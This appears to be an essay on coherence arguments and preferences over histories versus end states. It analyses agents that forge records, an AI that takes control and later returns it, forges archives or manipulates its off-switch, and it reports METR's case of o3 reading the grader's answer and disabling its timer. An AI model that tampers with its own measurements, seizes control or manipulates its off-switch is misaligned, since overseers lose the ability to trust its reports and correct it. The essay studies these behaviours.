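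Wentworth's reply is right about the theorem, but it doesn't rule out the rewritten preference. In a partially observed process, the values can depend on the hidden state even though the agent can respond only to what it observes. The equality of expected values above holds in this kind of process. To exclude the rewritten preference, we would also have to require that the values depend only on what the agent can observe, and uncertainty doesn't imply that.

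Uncertainty also gives an observer a new way to explain odd behaviour. In a later version of his post, Ngo suggests that an agent whose beliefs we can't see is coherent if some starting beliefs and some coherent preferences together make all its actions look best to it. But an observer sees only a limited number of actions, and some set of starting beliefs will always justify them. The twitching walker might want only to end at place 0 and believe that somebody will carry him there if he keeps twitching. We could require the beliefs to be reasonable, but Ngo says that this is vague and that nobody agrees on what it means. Wentworth and Lorell would like to derive an agent's probabilities as well as its values from its behaviour, but they say their theorem doesn't address this further problem.

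### Do different paths really lead to the same place?

When Byrnes described the rewritten preference, he called it "kind of an irrelevant technicality", because the world is full of different ways to reach what is, as far as anyone can measure, the same endpoint.

One participant in the discussion answered that paths merge in every description of the world, but not in the world itself. An objection to this was that a fast and a slow algorithm can compute the same function. The reply was that a function is an abstraction, so the merging happens in the description. The defender of the example answered that the behaviour is real too, and that something in a description can also be in the world.

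The two sides were partly talking about different things. If two computers both print 42, that shows only that they share one feature, their output. Both sides can accept that paths merge when only certain features count and stay separate when every feature counts.

The participant who thought that only descriptions contain merging paths also made a more useful point about chaos. A small nudge can grow into a difference that anybody could measure, even though nobody could have predicted the result. The lie at the party is such a nudge, because it moves the air differently from the truth, and within weeks or months this could change the weather. By 2050, the lie might have made the difference between a wet midnight and a dry one, in which case the two histories would end in different macrostates after all.

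But this doesn't help the agent rank macrostates. Rain at midnight is no evidence of a lie if the truth was just as likely to lead to rain. Honest and dishonest histories can each end in rain or in dry weather, depending on details of the air in 2031 that nobody knew. The test covers every possible history, so the preference still fails it.

We can also say how badly it fails. Let $P$ be the probabilities of the final macrostates if the agent lies, and $Q$ the probabilities if it tells the truth. Define

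$$\delta = \frac12\sum_c |P(c) - Q(c)|.$$

The quantity $\delta$ is 0 if the choice makes no difference to the odds and 1 if the two choices can't lead to the same macrostate. For any $w$ with values between 0 and 1, the expected values of lying and telling the truth differ by at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is one in a million, no such preference about macrostates can favour the truth by more than a millionth, whereas the original preference favours it by 0.8 in the earlier example. A remark in a published report might have a $\delta$ close to 1, so a preference about macrostates could match the original fairly well for that one remark.

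### Who chooses the macrostates?

The result of the test depends on how we group the microstates. If we put every microstate with an honest past in one group and the rest in another, the preference never to lie passes at once. Nobody could recognise these groups by looking at the world, but the test allows them.

A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* made this the main objection to the whole approach. A preference about the route usually leaves some difference in the final state. If we say this difference doesn't matter, we are judging states by properties that interest us. The claim that an advanced AI system will have preferences about those properties is then much stronger, and the theorems don't establish it. The commenter thought any system looks like an optimiser under some description, because we can choose a language in which whatever effects it has on a distant place have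 very short names, and then say the system was steering towards simple outcomes.

Ngo had met this problem when he restricted his claim to macroscopic facts. As with the second ice cream, people ignore details such as the pattern of static on a television, but no coherence condition requires an agent to ignore them. Ngo thinks that for Yudkowsky's prediction to have content, we would have to classify outcomes by the features that people consider important and leave out those that take time, such as keeping a promise, since these would reintroduce histories. He argues that the mathematical arguments no longer apply after these changes. He would rather drop formal coherence as a way to predict behaviour and use Shah's idea of goal-directedness, which is openly subjective.

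Shah reached a similar view in reply to a reader who said we should expect AI systems to have utility functions over states of the world. Shah answered that this was an intuition and that the mathematics doesn't require it. He also doubted that replacing histories with states would make the argument work, unless the states were very coarse and included only the features people care about. With more detailed states, the twitching robot would again count as maximizing a utility function.

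Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a lot about decision theory, tried to choose the groups without relying on what people find important. He proposed putting two histories in the same group if no optimisation process that could affect our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Suppose a robot twitches left or right a thousand times in a random order. There are about $10^{301}$ possible orders, and no optimisation process is likely to distinguish between them. They all belong to one group, so no utility function over groups can favour the robot's actual order, and its behaviour is no longer trivially optimal. Dai noted that decision theorists often use coarse outcomes anyway.

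Ngo answered that this makes the argument depend on which goals are likely, and that coherence then adds little to it. Dai replied that it was still a reasonable reading of Yudkowsky's claim and that it avoids Shah's criticism. He seems to have shown that the claim need not be empty. However, the proposal is partly circular. If the robot itself counts as an optimisation process aiming at its particular order, then something does distinguish that order from the others. So we would have to decide which systems are optimisers before drawing the groups that are meant to help us decide.

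Dai's proposal also gives little support to the idea that every preference is about states, because it groups whole histories. People care about lies, and a company that trains AI systems may penalise lying, so an honest history and a dishonest one would probably fall into different groups even if they end in the same macrostate.

Wentworth answered the commenter's objection differently. He said his theorem doesn't need a list of interesting resources, only a notion of space and time, so that we can say what is far from the agent. Distance is much less subjective than importance. But distance alone doesn't exclude the rewritten preference, which concerns the state of the world almost 19 years after the party. It excludes the preference only if we also ignore microscopic traces, which again requires us to choose which features count. Wentworth and Lorell come close to admitting this when they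 write that coherence concerns utility "over some specific stuff".

Wentworth also mentioned an older argument of his, which he still thinks is correct but no longer emphasises. He argued that people will train AI systems to use certain resources efficiently because they care about those resources and can easily measure them. This gives a practical reason to describe such systems in human terms, but it depends on how people build them. The commenter accepted that training would shape a system's preferences but doubted that it would produce a maximiser of those resources.

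The best reason to exclude strange groupings is that no agent can tell which group the present microstate belongs to. This is a better reason than saying that they are too complicated for any physical agent to use. The commenter doubted that claim, since even a rock drifting through space acts as if it were maximising some strange function of the world's history. The rewritten preference also has a short description, so complexity is a poor reason to reject it.

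In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits it. It has to fit the preferences the agent actually has. If so, the twitching robot is coherent only if it wants to twitch, and the relevant outcomes are the ones the robot distinguishes, not ones an observer chooses. This standard is better in principle, but applying it requires learning an agent's preferences without just inferring them from its behaviour.

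We can also base the groups on what the agent can detect, which is how we defined macrostates at the start of this section. An observer can then be wrong about the groups, because they depend on the agent's senses, memory and instruments. The boundaries between them are still not perfectly sharp. Suppose the agent's thermometer only registers differences of at least 0.1 degrees. The agent can't tell 20.00 from 20.06, or 20.06 from 20.12, but can tell 20.00 from 20.12, so somebody has to decide where one group ends and the next begins. A better thermometer would move the boundaries, and so would a larger budget for searching old records.

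Fortunately, the verdict on the agent that prefers never to lie doesn't depend on exactly where the boundaries are. We can use the same groups throughout, so that a history becomes a sequence of macrostates,

$$(c_0, c_1, \dots, c_T).$$

The agent can tell in 2031 whether it is lying, so the lie appears in the sequence, but by midnight it can no longer tell, so the lie no longer affects which $c_T$ are possible. Any grouping gives this result if it separates a lie from a truth as the agent speaks but is too coarse to follow the traces through years of moving air and escaping light. To get a different result, an observer has to use ordinary distinctions in 2031 and microscopic ones in 2050.

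## Comparing what the agents would do

Two agents can avoid lying for different reasons. Agent P (for "past") prefers never to tell a lie before 1 January 2050, while agent R (for "record") prefers that the records at midnight show no lie. They may behave the same way for years, so an observer needs situations in which they would choose differently to tell them apart.

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes imagined an AI system that cares about what a logbook contains on a future date, and considered two extreme cases. If the system can hack the logbook, it will. R could lie freely for 24 years and correct the entries in the last minute. If the logbook is perfect and unhackable, R can keep it clean only by not lying, so it behaves like P. Byrnes thinks it then makes little sense to describe the system as caring about the state of the world in 2050. Its designers have given it a preference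 about history, and the logbook is just part of how they did so.

If records are as abundant as the commenter says, the real world is close to the second case. But R only has to deal with the records that could expose its own lies. How much protection the records give therefore depends on the lie, and none survive that could expose a lie about the remark at the party.

### What a forgery costs

Suppose that a lie gains the agent $b$, that an honest past is worth $w$ to P, and that a clean record is worth $w$ to R. Either agent can give up $f$ to forge the record, and the forgery always works.

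| Choice | Value to P | Value to R |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | $w$ | $w$ |
| Lie and leave the record alone | $b$ | $b$ |
| Lie and forge the record | $b - f$ | $b + w - f$ |

Forging never helps P, so P lies only if $b > w$. R lies if either of the last two rows beats the first, which means

$$b > \min(w, f).$$

Suppose $w = 10$ and $b = 6$. If forging reduces the payoff by 2, R gets 14 by lying and forging and only 10 by telling the truth, so it lies. P gets 10 by telling the truth and at most 6 by lying, so it tells the truth. If forging reduces the payoff by 20, R gets −4 by lying and forging, so both agents tell the truth. Someone who watched them only when forging reduced the payoff a lot would see no difference between them.

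If $b$ rises to 12, both agents lie. Afterwards, P leaves the record alone, while R gives up 2 to clean it up.

Records also disappear without anybody's help. Suppose that a trace of the lie survives until just before midnight with probability $d$, and that R can wait to see whether it does. R then lies if

$$b > d\,\min(w, f).$$

With $w = 10$, $b = 6$ and $f = 20$, R lies whenever $d$ is below 0.6, but it would never pay for a forgery. At the party $d$ is practically zero, so R would lie for almost any gain, while P would still tell the truth.

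Having many records has the opposite effect. Suppose that several records of the lie are certain to survive, that R can alter each one successfully with a probability of 95%, and that a single failure exposes it. If the whole attempt costs 2, lying and forging $n$ records reduces R's expected value by

$$2 + 10\,(1 - 0.95^n).$$

This is 5.7 for nine records and just over 6 for ten. With a gain of 6, R lies if there are nine records and tells the truth if there are ten, so keeping one more copy can be worthwhile even when every copy is easy to alter.

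A test with one opportunity to lie can also miss a difference that would appear over a longer period. Suppose $w$ is 100, each lie gains 6, and R can give up 20 once for access to the archive and then change as many entries as it likes. One lie doesn't gain enough to justify giving up 20, so both agents pass a single test. But R starts lying if it expects at least four opportunities, which would gain 24, while P starts only if it expects at least seventeen, which would gain 102. Unlike P, R also has a reason to seek access to the archive before it has told any lies.

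### Honest records and clean records

An archivist could test the agents by announcing that she will replace every record with a clean one on the last day. This would remove R's reason to be honest but not P's. She could also record a lie that the agent never told. If neither agent cares about its reputation, R would give up as much as $w$ to have the entry removed, and P would give up nothing.

P may still want records for information. Suppose it has forgotten whether it has lied, thinks the probability is one half, and can now gain 6 by lying. An honest past is again worth 10. Telling the truth has an expected value of 5, so P lies and gets 6. If it could first consult an accurate record, it would stay honest when the record was clean and lie when it wasn't, for an expected value of

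$$\tfrac12\cdot 10 + \tfrac12\cdot 6 = 8.$$

P would therefore pay up to 2 to see an accurate record but nothing to see one that somebody had cleaned up. R would prefer the cleaned-up record.

These tests assume that nothing else depends on the record. P might forge it to avoid losing its job, and R might be honest because it expects an audit. A single choice is therefore weak evidence of what an agent cares about. Varying how difficult or risky it is to forge the record, while keeping everything else the same, helps because this affects how often R lies but not how often P does.

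An agent that ranks complete microstates passes the same tests as P, and must agree with P on everything else, because the two preferences give every plan the same expected value. Lying and forging leads to a microstate whose past contains a lie and then a forgery, and that microstate gets no credit for honesty under the rewritten preference. To succeed, a forgery would have to produce a microstate that an honest history could also have produced, and reversible laws make that impossible. Even if the agent could run the air in the neighbour's kitchen backwards, as Hahn did with nuclear spins, something in the equipment or the surroundings would end up different.

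The complete microstate is therefore like Byrnes's perfect logbook. He adds that an agent with this preference wouldn't appear to be pursuing a distant goal. If an agent cares about how the world will be in ten years, an observer can guess that it will seek power without knowing which outcome it wants. That guess is much less reliable for an agent that cares about the next five seconds, and it fails for one that cares only about what it is doing now. The agent that ranks microstates has a preference about 2050, but nothing it does after a lie can make up for the lie.

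### Remaining in control and ending up in control

Byrnes's contrast between people remaining in control and ending up in control involves the same difference. He sketches an AI system that makes paperclips and gives each plan two scores, one for how well it fits the idea that there will be lots of paperclips and one for how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. It then combines the scores, perhaps by averaging them. Suppose that it is considering these plans:

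| Plan | Paperclips | People remain in control | People end up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask permission throughout | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Take control in 2030 and return it in 2049 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Take control and keep it | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

If the system averages the first two columns of scores, asking permission scores highest at 0.8, and the other plans score 0.45 and 0.5. If it uses "end up" instead of "remain", the highest-scoring plan is taking control and returning it, at 0.95.

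A third version of the preference is that the records in 2050 should show that people were always in control. An AI system that has taken control may find these records easier to forge, because it may also have taken over the archives and the news, and may be able to intimidate the witnesses. Forgery would otherwise seem extremely difficult, since millions of people would remember losing control, but that difficulty gives little protection if taking control removes it.

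Caring about history is not a safeguard in itself. One commenter cited Alex Turner, who studies power-seeking in AI systems, as finding that preferences about histories would lead to even more power-seeking than preferences about states. Byrnes's proposal depends on which history the system prefers.

Another commenter objected that the system would also plan to fool whatever recognises that people are in control. Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. The idea of saving the rainforest is in her own head, and she judges plans by her own understanding of them. Like P, she would refuse a machine that would make her believe she had saved it. The example shows that an agent can care about more than its own later beliefs. It doesn't show that training would produce such an agent, since a system that learned from a detector's output might learn to care about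 the detector.

Sally's idea of saving the rainforest may also differ from other people's. Byrnes imagines asking her and a colleague, Ahmed, whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count, or whether an atom-by-atom simulation would. They would probably disagree about some cases, and one might then do something the other strongly opposed. Byrnes considers this a hard, unsolved problem for his proposal.

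Control raises a further difficulty because it partly concerns what would happen if people tried to use it. Suppose an AI system prefers histories in which somebody presses its off-switch and the system turns off to histories in which somebody presses the switch and the system stays on. A commenter pointed out that this preference gives the system a reason to influence whether anybody presses the switch, and wanted the system's utility to depend on what pressing the switch would cause. Byrnes suggested ranking complete histories by whether the system had behaved well throughout, with low scores for disabling the switch or manipulating people. This can cover at least some of the cases in which nobody presses the switch, because the history still includes whether the system cut the switch's wire.

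### Future states or whole worlds?

In an online argument in 2025 and 2026, critics told Byrnes that he had misunderstood what Yudkowsky means by an agent that pursues consequences. One said that Yudkowsky means preferences about whole worlds, including their pasts, and that a decision influences which world is real. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky usually specifies what the people in his examples care about. Yudkowsky had also written that valuing a comfortable feeling of certainty while deciding is not mathematically improper. Byrnes wasn't persuaded, but he reworded his article so that it no longer attributed the narrower view to Yudkowsky.

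The critic who spoke of whole worlds advised Byrnes to study decision theory. Byrnes called this beside the point because decision theory tells agents how to get what they want, whether or not what they want is in the future. The critic then brought up a thought experiment called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is very good at predicting people finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. By then he is already safe, and paying only makes him poorer. According to the critic, this shows that someone can have preferences about past events that their decision still influences.

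Byrnes's point about decision theory seems to hold for this example too. The hitchhiker wants to be alive tomorrow with as much money as possible, which is an ordinary preference about a later state. His difficulty is how to reason about the link between his payment and the driver's earlier prediction.

Saying that preferences are about whole worlds also doesn't settle whether an agent will forge records. P and R both rank whole worlds, but P ranks them by whether it lied in them, and R by what their records show in 2050. Byrnes made much the same point as Shah, that you can't predict anything from a utility function until somebody puts constraints on it.

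The critic's better argument was that Byrnes had not said exactly how his system would weigh its preferences against one another. Somebody has to write the preference down, not just say that it is possible, and a function with all the properties Byrnes wants might be so complex that an AI system would be unlikely to learn it. Using one utility function in some situations and a second in others wouldn't solve this, because while the system was using the first, it would have a reason to modify itself so that it never switched. For P, the trade-off is a comparison between $b$ and $w$, which is easy to write down once somebody has defined a lie. Nobody has written down anything comparable for people remaining in control, and Byrnes said he didn't claim to have a solution.

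### Children and the copying machine

Psychologists have run experiments that resemble these tests. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged three to six a machine that seemed to copy objects exactly. It was really a conjurer's cabinet into which a hidden accomplice put replicas, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. Some children had brought a toy or blanket that they slept with every night, and the others had brought a toy they merely liked. The experimenters asked each child to choose between the original and the copy.

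Children who had brought an ordinary toy tended to choose the copy, perhaps because a toy from a copying machine was exciting. Most children with a special toy wanted the original. According to Nathalia Gjersoe, who helped run the studies, their most common reaction to the idea of taking home a copy was horror, and a few obedient children agreed and then burst into tears (Jarrett, 2013, *The psychology of stuff and things*). The same children were happy to take a copy of the experimenter's toy.

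Accounts differ on how many children refused to let their special toy go into the machine. The University of Bristol says a quarter and Jarrett says four, but Gelman and Echelbarger (2019), in *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion*, say most did. Hood worked at the university, so its figure is probably the safest.

In a second study, Hood and Bloom showed six-year-olds a metal goblet. They told some that it was special because it was made of precious metal, and others that it had belonged to the Queen. The children who were told about the metal thought a copy was worth as much as the original, but those who were told about the Queen valued the original more than the copy.

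These children's choice is evidence that they care about history only if they believe the copy is perfect. Otherwise, a preference about the object's present features could explain it. Hood and Bloom suggest that children believe a special object has an invisible essence that the machine can't copy, so a child may care about something she thinks is in the toy now. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), Hood and other researchers used a live hamster and found signs that young children regard some mental properties as distinct from physical ones. A child may therefore not believe that the experimenter's "exact copy" is exact.

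Washing can help separate the two explanations, because it can remove a physical trace but can't change who owned something. Gelman and Echelbarger describe a study in which sterilising a celebrity's possession lowered the value adults put on it. In another, children were more willing to lend a favourite object to a bad character after a thorough cleaning. Both results suggest that people care partly about a trace. But *Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects* found no significant difference in how children valued worn and unworn things belonging to famously good owners, which fits a concern with ownership itself. For famously bad owners, physical contact did reduce the value.

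Gelman and Davidson (2016), in *Young children's preference for unique owned objects*, asked 36 three-year-olds to choose between an old, visibly used toy and a new one of the same kind. The children preferred the old toy only when it was their own, and they didn't expect the researcher to share this preference. This shows that the children didn't simply like worn toys, though the test differed from Hood and Bloom's because the new toys weren't exact copies.

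Hood described a study of adults in The Psychologist's *How does the psychology of ownership differ between Western and Eastern cultures?* (2014). He and his colleagues asked more than 800 people, mostly from the United States and India, to value a work of art, a celebrity's sweater, a dinosaur bone and a moon rock, and then perfect copies of each. Both groups generally valued the originals more, but the Indian participants did not value the sweater significantly more than its copy. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* reports the same cultural difference in a follow-up with 609 adults, who imagined a sweater belonging to their favourite living celebrity. However, people may value an original highly because they think other buyers would pay that much for it. The crying children were not planning to sell their blankets, so they are better evidence on this point.

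None of these experiments required anybody to forge a record, but parents sometimes do. Gelman and Echelbarger quote a parenting website that recommends buying an identical spare toy and swapping the two from time to time, so that both smell and feel the same. If the child never notices, she may be content with the spare. That doesn't show that she is indifferent to which toy she has, just as P's false memory of an honest life doesn't show that P is indifferent to lying. To find out what she prefers, somebody has to tell her about the swap and let her choose.

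### A model that interfered with its timer

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described a case of OpenAI's model o3 interfering with the measurement of its own work. o3 had been asked to write a program to do a calculation on a graphics processor as fast as possible. Its program searched the grading software for the correct answer, which the software had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the timer no longer measured how long the work took. R would do this if it cared about the recorded time. But an agent that cared about writing fast programs might do it too, if it couldn't make this one any faster and wanted a good score for some other reason. A system with no preference about either could also do it, if its training had reinforced whatever raised its scores. A tester could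 begin to separate these explanations by making the timer harder to tamper with, or by removing the score and checking whether o3 still tried to write a fast program.
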